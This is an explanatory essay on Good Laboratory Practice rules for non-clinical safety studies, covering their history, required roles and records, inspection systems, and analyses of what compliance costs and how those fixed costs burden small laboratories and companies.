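# The cost of Good Laboratory Practice and who can afford to produce regulatory data

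## What Good Laboratory Practice requires, and of whom

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of legal rules for how laboratories plan, run, record, check and archive the safety studies that companies send to regulators. The studies are non-clinical, meaning they use animals, cells or other test systems instead of human volunteers. They cover products such as medicines, pesticides, food additives, cosmetics and industrial chemicals. GLP does not specify which tests to run. Each country's authorities decide what data they want on a product, and separate test guidelines describe the methods.

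Compliance costs money, and a laboratory has to spend much of it before its first study. The rules therefore affect who can produce regulatory data, the study results that authorities use to make decisions about products. The same issue would arise in any other field that adopted a similar standard, including the testing of advanced AI models.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote its GLP rules after it inspected a small number of laboratories in 1975. *Regulation of animal care and research*, an account of the final rule, reports that inspectors found careless experiments, poorly trained staff, data that nobody had reviewed, data missing from reports, and companies that had never checked their contractors' work. Congress responded by giving the FDA 600 new posts and $16 million. The most notorious case was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then the largest private laboratory in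 the country. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all tests in private US laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, and its fraud ended in criminal convictions. The FDA proposed rules in November 1976 and published the final version in December 1978, which took effect on 20 June 1979. By 1984 the FDA had concluded that the problems found in its early inspections were the exception in the industry. That is compatible with the Industrial Bio-Test figures, since one bad laboratory can spoil a large share of the evidence if it is big enough. *Going GLP* (2016), a US Army toxicology laboratory's account of becoming compliant, explains that the Environmental Protection Agency has parallel rules for pesticides and industrial chemicals.

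### Who does what

The sponsor is the company or body that commissions a study, pays for it and submits the results to the regulator, which decides about the product. The test facility is the laboratory or site where the study takes place. A drug company that tests its own compound in its own laboratory is both sponsor and test facility. If it hires another company to do the work, that company is a contract research organization (CRO). A national GLP monitoring authority inspects test facilities and audits studies. In some countries it is part of the same agency as the regulator.

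A sponsor that hires a contractor remains responsible for the data it submits. It must tell the contractor that the study falls under GLP and satisfy itself that the contractor can comply. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings Post Conference Report* (1979), which the agency still lists as final guidance, bases the sponsor's role in quality assurance on whether the contractor has a working quality assurance unit. If so, the sponsor looks over the unit's staff, premises and procedures and reviews the final report. If not, the sponsor must do all the quality assurance itself and audit the report as well. A laboratory without its own quality staff can therefore still take part if its client has some.

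The test facility's management appoints one scientist as study director for each study. The study director is responsible for the whole study, including the interpretation and reporting of results, and cannot share that responsibility. A quality assurance unit inspects the study and audits its report. The FDA's definition allows the unit to be a single person, but nobody may check a study that they direct or work on. This condition is demanding for a laboratory with four employees.

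### What a laboratory needs before its first study

A laboratory needs written standard operating procedures (SOPs), which are approved instructions for routine tasks. In the US, the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) lists twelve subjects that SOPs must cover at a minimum, including preparing animal rooms, handling the test substance, dealing with animals found dead, examining tissue, storing data and calibrating equipment. The laboratory also keeps every old version with its date, so that an inspector can check which instruction applied on any past date.

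The laboratory must record each inspection, calibration and repair of its equipment. For a repair after a breakdown, the record must describe the defect, how and when someone discovered it, and what the laboratory did about it. The laboratory must also keep a job description and an up-to-date summary of training and experience for everyone who works on or supervises a study. The quality assurance unit keeps a master schedule of all studies at the site, listing the sponsor, study director and current status of each.

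The rule also requires enough separate space to keep species, projects and test substances apart where mixing them could affect a study. The laboratory must have an archive that only authorized people may enter, with a named person in charge. The international version of GLP adds that the laboratory must validate its computer systems, which means showing that they do what the study needs. Much of this is a fixed compliance cost, the same for one study a year as for a hundred.

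### One rat study, from protocol to archive

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug harms rats when mixed into their feed for 90 days, and will send the results to the FDA. It hires a contract research organization (CRO), whose management appoints a study director.

The first document is the protocol. It states the study's purpose, identifies the drug, and describes the rats by number, strain, sex, age, weight range and supplier. It also sets the doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the measurements and their frequency, the steps to reduce bias, and the statistical methods. Naming the statistical methods in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis once the results are in. The sponsor approves the protocol, and the study officially begins on the day the study director signs it. Any later change needs a written reason and the study director's dated signature,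 and stays on file with the original.

Before dosing, the sponsor or the CRO determines the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of the drug, and whether the drug is stable in storage. Because the study lasts more than four weeks, the laboratory keeps a reserve sample of every batch. It also checks that the drug is mixed evenly into the feed, since an uneven mix would give some rats more than the stated dose and others less, and it repeats the concentration measurements during the study. The ordinary feed and water are analysed periodically for contaminants that might affect the result.

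The rats go into isolation on arrival while staff assess their health. Staff give each rat an identification and label its cage with the information needed to tell that rat from the others.

From here on, most of the work is recording. A technician who weighs a rat writes the weight down at once, in ink, with the date and initials. To correct a wrong figure, the technician leaves the first entry legible, gives the reason, and signs and dates the change. Electronic records must likewise identify the person responsible and preserve the original value. When a rat dies early, staff follow the SOPs for dead animals and postmortem examination, and label each tissue sample with the study, animal, sample type and date. Any departure from an SOP needs the study director's authorization and a note in the raw data.

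The quality assurance unit inspects the study at intervals. Its inspectors sign a record of what they inspected, what they found and what the laboratory did about it, and they immediately report anything that could undermine the study to the study director and management. An FDA inspector may check that these internal inspections took place, and when, but does not routinely see the findings, which presumably gives the unit less reason to soften what it writes.

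When the animal work is over, the study director prepares the final report. It must describe every circumstance that may have affected the quality of the data and include the signed reports of the individual scientists, such as the pathologist. The quality assurance unit compares the report with the raw data and adds a signed statement with the dates of its inspections. The study officially ends when the study director signs the report. After that, mistakes can be corrected only through a formal amendment.

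The protocol, raw data, report and most preserved specimens then go into the archive, with an index. For a study that supports a marketing application, the FDA rule requires the laboratory to keep them for at least two years after approval or five years after submission, whichever period is shorter. If the CRO closes, the material passes to the sponsor's archive. The point of all this is that a stranger could take the boxes years later and reconstruct how each number in the report came about. (Whether 90 days of feeding was the right experiment is a separate matter, on which the paperwork has no bearing.)

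### Which studies the rules cover

Whether GLP applies depends on the purpose of a study, not its length or complexity. The US rule covers non-clinical safety studies that support, or are meant to support, an application to the FDA for permission to research or market a product. This wording was still in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *§ 58.1 Scope*). A short toxicity test falls under GLP if a company runs it to submit as evidence of safety, but not if the company runs it to pick the most promising of several candidate compounds.

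Range-finding studies are also exempt. These are small preliminary experiments that help a laboratory choose doses for the main study. According to the FDA's 1979 answers, the laboratory must label them as such, and the company must still include them in its application. The rules also don't cover basic research on whether a compound has any use, trials in humans, engineering tests of whether a medical device works, or routine quality control of finished products.

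The exemption that matters most to academics covers independent studies. A university toxicologist who tests a marketed chemical without the manufacturer's backing and publishes the result in a journal does not have to follow GLP. The manufacturer must submit the published study to the FDA, even though it had no control over how the toxicologist ran it. If the manufacturer wants to rely on the study in its application, it must show that the lack of GLP controls did not compromise the data. GLP requirements therefore apply to academic laboratories mainly when they want to produce the safety studies that sponsors submit, and the FDA then holds them to the same standard as industrial laboratories.

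### Why one compliant study is worth so much

Most countries with GLP rules follow the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adopted them in 1981 and revised them in its *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1997). They closely resemble the US rule, which also requires a study director, independent quality assurance, SOPs and an archive. Their scope is somewhat wider, as they also cover environmental studies in greenhouses and open fields and provide for studies spread over several sites.

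The principles matter commercially because the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires member countries to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed both the OECD test guidelines and GLP. Each government can draw its own conclusions from a study, but it cannot require a repeat just because the work was done abroad. In 2019 the OECD estimated that mutual acceptance saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

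For its data to be accepted under the OECD system, a test facility must follow GLP and have been inspected by a national GLP monitoring programme that has itself passed an OECD evaluation. A 1989 OECD act tied acceptance to monitoring, and the PMRA, Canada's pesticide regulator, credits that act with leading most member countries to set up monitoring programmes. The OECD counts seven non-member countries as full adherents to the system: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) reported that Argentina's participation covered industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides but not medicines.

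A sponsor that wants to sell a pesticide in ten countries can pay for one study instead of several if it chooses a laboratory inside the system. If it chooses one outside, foreign authorities have no obligation to accept the result, and the sponsor may have to pay for the work again. Few sponsors would take that risk to save a little on a study. A place in a national monitoring programme is therefore valuable to a laboratory that sells regulatory studies, but worth almost nothing to one that only publishes papers.

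### Inspection and certification

Countries differ in how a laboratory shows that it complies. In the United Kingdom it has to join a programme run according to *Good laboratory practice (GLP) for safety tests on chemicals*, guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA. The laboratory applies, and inspectors visit within 12 weeks to look at its premises and quality systems. Once it has dealt with their objections, it becomes a full member and receives a statement of GLP compliance. It then pays an annual fee based on how long an inspection of the site would take, and can expect another visit every 12 to 30 months. Members appear on a public list. The MHRA can suspend a laboratory's membership or withdraw GLP status from individual studies.

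The FDA inspects laboratories but does not issue certificates. In 1979, it said it had no list of compliant laboratories, only a list of those it had inspected. Anyone could request the inspection reports under freedom of information law. The company that submits a study states whether the work followed GLP. Accreditation by a private animal-care body does not replace an FDA inspection.

The FDA's sanctions come afterwards. The agency will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses an inspection, and it can disqualify a laboratory, which puts all of that laboratory's studies under suspicion. Disqualification is difficult, though, because the agency has to find that the laboratory broke the rules, that the breach damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures had failed or probably would fail.

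A new British laboratory must pass an inspection before it can sell regulatory studies, while a new American one can start work and be inspected later. The American laboratory still needs the same kind of quality assurance unit, procedures and archive from its first study, and it has no official document to show a cautious client. People often call laboratories in both countries "GLP-certified", though strictly the term fits only those where the authority issues a statement of compliance.

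## What a laboratory has to pay for

Most of the cost of GLP is staff time. The table lists the items roughly in the order a new laboratory encounters them.

| Item | Fixed or per study |
|---|---|
| Gap analysis | Fixed, paid once |
| Quality staff | Mostly fixed, though audit hours grow with the number of studies |
| SOPs | Fixed, with regular revision |
| Training | Fixed at the start, then again for each new employee |
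| Equipment qualification and software validation | Fixed, repeated when an instrument or program changes |
| Archive | Fixed for the room and the archivist, per study for filing and storage |
| First inspection | Fixed, paid once |
| Yearly upkeep | Mostly fixed |

### From the gap analysis to the first inspection

A gap analysis compares a laboratory's current practice with what GLP requires and lists what is missing. Millennium Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in Massachusetts, built a GLP laboratory to measure drug concentrations in study samples, and its scientists described the whole process in LCGC North America (2006), a trade magazine for chemists. They recommend paying an outside auditor for the gap analysis, but not a CRO, because many CROs see a company's own laboratory as a competitor or a customer.

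How long the rest takes depends heavily on a laboratory's starting point. *Implementation of Good Clinical Laboratory Practice (GCLP) guidelines* describes a group of research laboratories that adopted a related standard for laboratories that test clinical trial samples. A central quality unit assessed each laboratory and drew up a plan for it. Those with more experience of quality systems needed as little as three months, while the slowest took about two years.

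Quality staff are probably a laboratory's largest cost over its lifetime. The Millennium scientists distinguish quality control, which means checking the data as the laboratory produces them, from quality assurance, which means auditing the work from outside it. They found that even a fairly small facility could keep one quality control scientist busy full time with checking every result, tracking errors, managing outside contractors and revising SOPs. The quality assurance unit was an additional cost, although they accept that a unit with an experienced analyst devoted to checking could do both jobs.

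They also warn against saving money by having an existing auditor do the audits as overtime. If an audit takes several months, the laboratory will meanwhile have produced several more studies, all potentially with the same flaw. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016), a cost analysis of a planned extension of the rules, reports that inspectors cited organizational and personnel failings more often than any other kind in every year from 2006 to 2012. These failings include cases where a study director, a quality assurance unit or management did not do their job.

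There are cheaper arrangements. A scientist from the same laboratory can audit a study in which he or she has no part, or the laboratory can buy audits from outside. In GLPMA's *contract QA*, the British monitoring authority sets out what it expects of a hired service: experience relevant to the laboratory's work, a background in regulated laboratories, and knowledge of the current British, European and OECD documents. Some universities sell the service internally. The University of Maryland's Quality Systems Office divides its GLP work on a study into four billable stages, which are start-up, experiment, close-out and archiving. For the individual research group, this turns a salary it would have to pay every year into a charge it pays only when it has a study. (The university still has to employ the office's staff in between.)

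SOPs mainly take the time of experienced people. Millennium had a core team of GLP veterans write its SOPs, and they kept the set as short as they could. A procedure became an SOP only if a regulation, an official guidance document, an inspector's past objection or a scientific reason called for it. Everything else stayed an informal business practice. This saves work because the laboratory has to follow and maintain every SOP it writes. A CRO has less freedom to keep its set short because it must accommodate all its clients' competing ideas about how to do things.

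The Millennium scientists want training records to include explicit warnings against back-dating and reporting false results, so that nobody can later claim ignorance. Laboratories must pay to train each new employee, so training costs more where people leave often.

Equipment qualification means showing, with records, that an instrument is correctly installed, runs to its specification and performs properly in actual use. Qualification and software validation can become very expensive if a laboratory uses the same equipment for GLP work and exploratory research, because it may then have to validate all of it. Millennium avoided this by giving GLP work a separate laboratory, where it initially had to qualify only two instrument systems and three freezers. Consultants supplied draft test plans and on-site help, and Millennium's own staff ran the tests. A separate area is good value for a company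 with spare space, but a university group with one mass spectrometer shared by six projects may have to buy a second one.

A laboratory pays the same for its archive room and archivist however few studies it runs. Each study adds paper, specimens and electronic files, which the laboratory keeps for years after the sponsor's last payment. Electronic data need their own procedure. Millennium's included a strict system for naming files, and the scientists recommend read-only copies on permanent media to protect the data against disk failure and later alteration.

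The first inspection costs mainly preparation beforehand and corrections afterwards. British inspectors will examine study data as well if the laboratory has any yet.

From then on, the laboratory pays the monitoring fee and the cost of calibration, retraining, revising SOPs and further inspections. The MHRA decides when to inspect again based partly on the number and severity of the deficiencies it found last time and on how much GLP work the laboratory does, so a well-run small laboratory may be inspected less often.

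Once a laboratory has all of this in place, each additional study adds comparatively little to the cost. According to the Millennium scientists, many drug companies that examine their own accounts find it cheaper to analyse GLP samples in-house than to send them out. The saving is greatest in studies with many samples, because contract laboratories tend to charge by the sample. A company with only a few samples a year would presumably find it cheaper to send them out.

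### The inspection fee is a minor cost

A British test facility pays an annual monitoring fee that depends on inspection time. For 2026 to 2027 the fee is £1,916 in category 7 (the lowest), £3,834 in category 6, £7,667 in category 5, £15,334 in category 4, £23,001 in category 3, £30,668 in category 2 and £38,335 in category 1.

Suppose that one quality officer costs a British employer £45,000 a year in pay, pension contributions and payroll tax. The lowest fee would cover about two weeks of that officer's time, and the category 4 fee about four months. Even the top fee is less than one officer's annual cost, and a site that takes long enough to inspect to incur it probably employs several. Abolishing the fee would therefore do little for a laboratory that cannot afford quality staff.

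The fee is also lower for smaller laboratories, unlike the other fixed costs. A category 7 facility pays a twentieth of what a category 1 facility pays, but it can't reduce the cost of an independent auditor in the same way unless it hires one by the day.

### The FDA's estimate of the paperwork

American agencies have to estimate how much time their information requirements take. The FDA's latest notice on GLP appears in the Federal Register's *04/30/2026 Issue* (2026). PRIA, a service that tracks regulations, gives the notice's totals in its summary, *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026). The FDA counts 300 respondents and estimates that together they spend 517,849 hours a year on reporting and 786,308 on recordkeeping. The total is 1,304,157 hours, or about 4,350 per respondent, which is the work of about two full-time employees at roughly 2,080 hours a year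 each.

The figure is an average, and it covers paperwork only. The totals match those in the FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2023), which breaks them down by activity. Dividing each line by 300 gives the hours for an average laboratory:

| Activity | Hours per laboratory per year |
|---|---|
| Writing final study reports | 1,666 |
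| Retaining records in the archive | 981 |
| Quality assurance unit's records | 910 |
| Protocols | 503 |
| Records on the test substance and its mixtures | 167 |
| Quality assurance statements for reports | 60 |
| SOPs | 42 |
| Animal care records | 8 |
| Equipment records | 5 |
| Personnel records | 4 |

Paperwork for SOPs, equipment and personnel, which a laboratory needs whatever its workload, takes about 51 hours, or just over 1% of the total. Nearly everything else grows with the number of studies, and the FDA assumes about 60 final reports per laboratory per year, so the estimate describes a busy laboratory that is already operating. A laboratory with one study a year would spend far less time on paperwork overall, though far more per study, so two salaries are not the minimum cost of entry. The FDA allows eight minutes for each of 302 SOP records, which might be enough to update and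 file a procedure but not to write one.

The FDA's estimate overstates the cost of GLP in part, because any competent laboratory would spend some of the same hours writing a plan and a report for a paid safety study even if no law required it. But it also understates the cost by including no capital, operating or maintenance costs. It leaves out the archive room, the consultants, and the hours spent calibrating a balance (as opposed to recording the calibration).

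The numbers themselves are also open to doubt. The FDA assumes 60.25 final reports per laboratory but only 15.38 protocols, although every study needs one of each, and its notice does not explain the difference. If the lower number were right for both, the average would fall by about 1,240 hours for reports alone. The inputs are also old. The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (1998) used the same hours per laboratory, with 400 laboratories instead of 300. A notice in the Federal Register (2005) already used 300, and the hours per laboratory have stayed essentially the same since, despite the shift from paper to electronic records.

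In 2023 the FDA said it was keeping the estimates based on its experience and informal conversations with respondents. Few people seem to have checked them. The consultation before the 2005 notice drew no comments, and the one before the 2023 notice drew one, about translation. The figure of two full-time staff is best taken as a rough order of magnitude for an established laboratory. The 2005 notice describes the facilities as typically belonging to "large entities", which it takes to include universities and government agencies.

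### What two research centres spent

Two academic centres have published figures on the cost of building a quality system from scratch, which official estimates of this kind don't show. One centre's figures are for GLP and the other's are for a looser standard.

The German Mouse Clinic in Munich, which has about 50 staff, examines genetically altered mice for other scientists and can measure more than 700 characteristics per animal. It did not need GLP because nobody submits its data in support of a drug application, and it chose ISO 9001, a general quality management standard for organizations of any kind. ISO 9001 has no equivalent of the GLP study director and does not make a safety study acceptable to a regulator. It also lets an organization decide which activities to include, and the clinic at first included only its standard screening work, not its exploratory projects. The clinic's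 costs are therefore likely to be lower than those of a GLP laboratory of the same size.

Certification still took two years. Throughout that time the clinic employed a full-time quality manager, who was then replaced by one of its own project managers, trained for the role, which now takes up half a post. A consultant trained the entire staff. The certification company charged about €6,500 for the initial certification, €3,000 for each annual check and €5,000 for recertification in the fourth year, and document management software cost about €2,200 a year. Audit fees for the first three years came to roughly €12,500, which would have covered the quality manager's salary for only a short time. The clinic also spent years rebuilding much of its data system and created a permanent post for a statistician. It does not count either as a cost of certification, although its decision to adopt a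 quality system prompted the review of its computing.

Staff resistance was another difficulty. Researchers who were used to planning their own work from day to day feared losing control of it, and nervous employees kept phoning to report minor problems before the first outside audit. The clinic says the mood improved once people got used to audits.

The University of Kentucky built its own GLP-compliant system. Its researchers had unusual expertise in delivering drugs into the brains of large animals with the help of magnetic resonance imaging, and companies that worked with them on early research wanted to continue with them into formal safety studies. The university estimates that it spent $623,000 on compliance over three years. About 52% of this, or $324,000, paid for staff and administrative time to write standard methods for the laboratory and its facilities. Another 47%, or $293,000,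 went on gap analyses, outside consultants and training for quality assurance staff. Maintaining and testing equipment took only 1%. The university cautions that the categories overlap, since the same person might set the test criteria for an instrument and then check it against them. Even so, most of the money almost certainly went on staff time, consultants and training. The university presumably owned most of the instruments already, and a laboratory that had to buy them would have a very different budget.

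Annual upkeep has averaged about 9% of the initial cost, or $56,000. Spending on consultants and on setting up the quality assurance unit fell furthest, to about 1% of its initial level. That is around $3,000, too little to pay an auditor's salary, so the university must count its quality staff under another heading or outside the calculation. The medical school dean's office helped with the initial costs, and the vice-president for research has supported the system since. A small independent laboratory has no such support, and $56,000 a year is probably too low an estimate for it.

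Kentucky's income from industry contracts rose 109%, from $3.5 million in the six years before it had a GLP system to $7.3 million in the following six. The increase suggests that the investment was worthwhile, but contract income is not profit, because the university has to do the work it is paid for. Industry funding might also have grown without GLP, and there is no comparison with a similar centre that stayed outside it. The $623,000 investment was more than Kentucky's average annual contract income before the change, but companies were already asking it for GLP studies. A laboratory that spends the same amount in the hope of attracting clients takes a much larger risk.

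### Whether quality pays for itself

The people who run the Munich and Kentucky systems answer complaints about cost by arguing that doing without a quality system also costs money. A laboratory's budget includes the quality manager's salary but has no line for repeated experiments, lost samples or weeks spent finding the source of a strange result, so laboratories compare a visible cost with one they treat as zero.

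The Mouse Clinic was once unsure of the identity of some mice in a group and asked the partner laboratory that had sent them to redo the genetic tests. Tissue samples arrived, but the list matching sample numbers to mice was on somebody's personal device, which the rest of the team could not access. The analysis was held up for more than four weeks. The clinic now labels samples with barcodes and keeps such lists in a shared folder, which costs almost nothing by comparison.

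The general version of the argument divides the cost of quality into the cost of achieving it and the cost of failure. Achieving quality requires prevention (training, maintenance, planning) and appraisal (calibration, audits, checks). A failure costs less if the laboratory catches the problem before delivering the result than if it has to recall the result afterwards. In Menichino's 1992 cost model for a hospital laboratory, the total was about 35% of operating costs, with 25% for failure and 10% for achieving quality. If those proportions held elsewhere, a laboratory could double its spending on prevention and appraisal and still save money, provided that this cut its failure costs by more than 40%.

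That condition is where the argument gets difficult. The fact that failures cost more than prevention on average does not tell a laboratory how many failures the next quality officer would prevent. Hospital laboratories also run the same tests thousands of times, so they can count their errors in a way that a research group with a new experiment every few months cannot. The Kentucky team acknowledges that comparable estimates for preclinical research are lacking and that failure costs are hard even to estimate. The Mouse Clinic likewise concedes that the financial gain can hardly be calculated in a research setting. So neither centre has shown that its system paid for itself through fewer errors. (Kentucky's additional contracts are a separate benefit, which came from access to clients.)

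Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe estimated in 2015 that irreproducible preclinical research costs the United States more than $28 billion a year. Their estimate assumes that half of such research cannot be reproduced, though a study that cannot be reproduced may still have some value. GLP does little to address many of the causes, such as weak experimental design and pressure to publish, but good records and well-characterized materials would help with some of the others.

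Some GLP requirements, such as keeping archives for years so that an inspector can reconstruct a study, mainly benefit the regulator and the public and were never meant to save the laboratory money. By the FDA's figures, archiving takes more time than keeping the quality assurance unit's own records. When GLP does save money, the savings don't always go to whoever pays for the system. A CRO that botches a study may have to repeat it at its own expense or lose the client, so it has a direct financial reason to prevent errors. A university group that publishes an unreliable result seldom pays for the experiments that other laboratories waste on it, but it would have to pay a quality officer's salary from its own grant.

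## How the cost reaches study prices and small laboratories

A laboratory recovers the cost of GLP by charging more for each study. How much more depends on the number of GLP studies it runs:

extra cost per study = fixed compliance cost ÷ number of studies + cost of the extra checks on each study

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends $300,000 a year on quality staff, SOPs, an archive and general upkeep, regardless of its workload. This fixed cost comes to $5,000 per study if the laboratory runs 60 studies a year, but $100,000 if it runs three. If audits, filing and other checks add $8,000 to each study, the totals per study are $13,000 and $108,000.

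A small laboratory can't simply pass this cost on to sponsors. Suppose that competition between large CROs has set the going rate, and sponsors pay $20,000 more for a GLP study than for the same work without GLP. After paying for the checks, the laboratory has $12,000 per study to put towards its annual fixed cost of $300,000, so it needs 25 studies a year to break even. With three studies, it loses $264,000. An extra study helps a small laboratory much more than a large one, since going from three studies to four cuts the fixed cost per study by $25,000, while going from 60 to 61 cuts it by $82. New laboratories are therefore at a disadvantage, because their cost per study is highest in the years when they have the fewest clients.

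The price of the study matters too, because an extra $100,000 adds 10% to a $1 million study but 250% to a $40,000 one. A small laboratory therefore has its best chance of competing in expensive studies, or in work that few others can do, such as the University of Kentucky's delivery of drugs into the brains of large animals.

The example probably exaggerates the gap, because a busy laboratory needs more auditors and a bigger archive than a quiet one. If the laboratory with 60 studies spends $900,000 a year, and the one with three hires an auditor by the day and spends $90,000, their fixed costs per study are $15,000 and $30,000, a ratio of two instead of twenty. As another rough check, Kentucky's real spending was $623,000 initially, plus $56,000 a year for upkeep. With the initial sum spread over ten years, the total is about $118,000 a year, or about $39,000 per study at three studies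 a year and $2,000 at 60. The small laboratory is worse off in each case, but the size of its disadvantage depends heavily on how cheaply it can buy independent quality assurance.

When a questioner raised the special problems of university laboratories in 1979, the FDA ruled out a lighter standard for small laboratories, because decisions about product safety are equally important whatever the size of the laboratory behind them. It had instead changed the final rule to simplify compliance for everyone. Such changes can still favour small laboratories if they reduce the fixed cost of compliance, whereas saving an hour per study benefits all laboratories equally.

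### Two early reports of higher prices

At the FDA's public briefings on GLP in 1979, someone asked how the rules had affected the cost of toxicology studies. The FDA had no estimate of its own, so it passed on one from the president of a large contract laboratory. He had said that a chronic rat study, which doses the animals over a long period, cost about $80,000 three years earlier and now cost nearly $250,000. He attributed half of the increase, about $85,000, to GLP, 30% to larger numbers of animals and 20% to inflation. On these figures, GLP alone would have slightly more than doubled the original price.

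This estimate is thin evidence. It comes from one unnamed executive whose company sold the studies, which gave him a reason to blame regulation for their price. The three years ran from roughly the FDA's first proposal to the date the final rule took effect. Laboratories were building their quality systems during that time, so some of the $85,000 may have been a one-off cost. His percentages add up to 100, which leaves nothing for higher profit margins, although laboratories with a good reputation could presumably charge more after Industrial Bio-Test lost its own. He also ran a large laboratory, so even if he was right, a small one may have faced a bigger increase.

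The other early figure comes from field trials of rodenticides, which are pesticides that kill rats and mice. These trials test the poison outdoors or in buildings instead of in a laboratory. Poché (1992), in *How GLP Provisions Influence Costs of Rodenticide Field Evaluations*, reported that the cost of field trials had risen by 40% to 200% (a tripling), depending on the type of study, since the Environmental Protection Agency's GLP standards of August 1989.

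Poché's range compares costs before and after the rules, so it would also include anything else that made trials more expensive in those years. He also wrote that smaller American companies were under a tremendous burden, which he blamed on the combination of more expensive studies, the cost of re-registering old products, and annual fees to the federal and state governments. His paper is therefore evidence that GLP contributed to small companies' difficulties, but it doesn't show how much.

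The 1979 estimate, an increase of about 106% due to GLP, falls within Poché's range. This agreement means little because the figures are ten years apart, and one is for long studies on caged rats while the other is for trials on wild rats. Both also describe the period just after new rules were introduced, when costs were probably highest.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable modern figure for how much GLP adds to the price of a study. Contract laboratories quote prices privately, and the people who advertise the difference generally have something to sell. Comparing quotes would also be misleading, because companies tend to use non-GLP studies for early exploration, with fewer animals and measurements. In a fair test, several laboratories, including small ones, would price the same protocol with and without GLP. In the absence of such a test, the most detailed public figures on what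 GLP requirements cost come from a rule that the FDA proposed in 2016.

### The 2016 proposal and its price

The FDA proposed replacing its existing requirements with a "GLP Quality System". The rule would have made a laboratory's management responsible for setting up the whole system and reviewing it periodically. Laboratories would have needed SOPs for writing and maintaining SOPs. The FDA would have gained explicit power to inspect and disqualify anyone who carried out any phase of a study. The rule would also have extended GLP to tobacco products and more kinds of medical device application, and made it easier to keep records electronically.

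The agency's main reason was that the 1978 rules were written for studies done in one building, while many modern studies involve several sites, contractors and subcontractors. It also had few inspectors. It completed and classified 40 to 81 GLP inspections a year from 2007 to 2012, and relied on sponsors and laboratory managers to do much of the checking.

The FDA's economists could not put a number on the benefits. They argued that without a new rule misconduct might continue on an "increasing trend", but their own figures support this only in part. The share of inspections that found serious violations was 7% in 2007, 12% in 2009 and 2% in 2012. Total citations per inspection also rose and fell. The exception was citations for organizational and personnel failings, which rose from 36 in 2007 to 54 in 2012 despite fewer inspections. The proposed rule was meant to address these failings,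 so the case for it was reasonable, but nobody could say whether the improvement would be worth the money.

The estimated cost to the whole industry was between $34.4 million and $69.3 million a year, with an average of $51.9 million. The estimate combines yearly costs with one-off costs spread over ten years at 7% interest. Nearly all of the cost is continuing paperwork, which accounts for $33.4 million of the lower estimate.

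The economists reached these totals by multiplying hours by wages, so any error in the hours carries through to the totals. For annual paperwork, the upper estimate is exactly double the lower one, which suggests that the range is a rough allowance for error. The largest single item is $10.5 million for recording the approval of protocols and their amendments. The economists assumed that 2,193 sponsors each keep 100 such records a year and spend an hour on each. But they also assumed 300 laboratories with about 60 final reports each, or roughly 18,000 studies a year. Each study would then need about 12 recorded approvals, which is possible for a long and troubled study but seems far too high as an average. With three per study, the cost would fall to about $2.6 million. The FDA expected the number to vary and asked for better data.

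The costs most relevant to small laboratories are the one-off ones, which the FDA estimated separately for each test facility:

| One-off cost per test facility | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and understanding the rule | $1,267 | $2,534 |
| Updating 12 SOPs | $4,148 | $11,406 |
| Writing 10 new SOPs | $12,962 | $28,515 |
| Training | $1,056 | $9,715 |
| Total | $19,432 | $52,171 |

A laboratory that runs 60 studies in the first year could recover this cost by adding about $320 to $870 to the price of each, while a laboratory that runs three would have to add about $6,500 to $17,400. The small laboratory could spread the cost over several years, but so could the larger one, and the ratio between their price increases would stay the same.

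These are the costs of upgrading a laboratory that already complies with GLP, and starting from nothing would cost much more. The FDA allowed 15 to 33 hours to write one new SOP, which at its wage rates is about $1,300 to $2,850. A newcomer that needed 100 of them would spend between $130,000 and $285,000. Kentucky's $324,000 for staff and administrative time on written methods looks plausible by this measure, since it would pay for somewhere between 110 and 250 SOPs. (The FDA took its hours for SOPs and training from a 2007 report on record-keeping by food manufacturers, so they may not suit a toxicology laboratory.)

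The wage assumptions also fit large organizations better than small ones. The economists priced an hour of sponsors' and managers' record-keeping at about $48, assuming that a filing clerk does three quarters of the work. A laboratory with four scientists may have no clerk. If its manager does all the work, the same hour costs $105.60 at the FDA's rate.

### Dental equipment makers

American agencies have to analyse whether a new rule would have a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses. The FDA divided its total by the number of sponsors, which gave an average of about $15,700 to $31,600 a year each, and compared this with the average revenue of businesses in each industry. Under the official definitions, a company with several hundred employees can still be small, and on that basis the cost came to less than 1% of revenue in every industry. A heavy burden appeared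 only when the economists split one industry, dental equipment and supplies, into finer groups:

| Employees | Establishments | Average revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 426 | $353,000 | 4.41% to 8.94% |
| 5 to 9 | 120 | $834,000 | 1.87% to 3.79% |
| 10 to 19 | 75 | $1.75 million | 0.89% to 1.80% |
| 20 to 49 | 72 | $5.47 million | 0.29% to 0.58% |
| 50 to 99 | 28 | $17.9 million | 0.09% to 0.18% |
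| 100 to 249 | 25 | $78.6 million | 0.02% to 0.04% |
| 250 to 499 | 7 | $94.4 million | 0.02% to 0.03% |

The FDA applied the same average cost to every company, so the percentages are higher for smaller companies only because their revenue is lower. Any fixed sum would produce the same pattern, so these figures are not strong evidence that GLP costs fall hardest on the smallest companies.

For most of the tiny companies, the percentages are almost certainly too high. A dental manufacturer with four employees might commission a safety study once every few years, if at all. About $4,800 of the $15,700 attributed to it is for approving 100 protocols and amendments a year, which it would not do. The FDA conceded that some of the smallest sponsors might pay less than the average, and that it did not know how many small dental companies commissioned such studies. It called the effects uncertain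 but still concluded that the rule would have a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses. More realistically, most of these companies would pay nothing in a typical year and a few would pay a lot in the year they need a study, because a CRO does not charge a small client less for a 90-day rat study.

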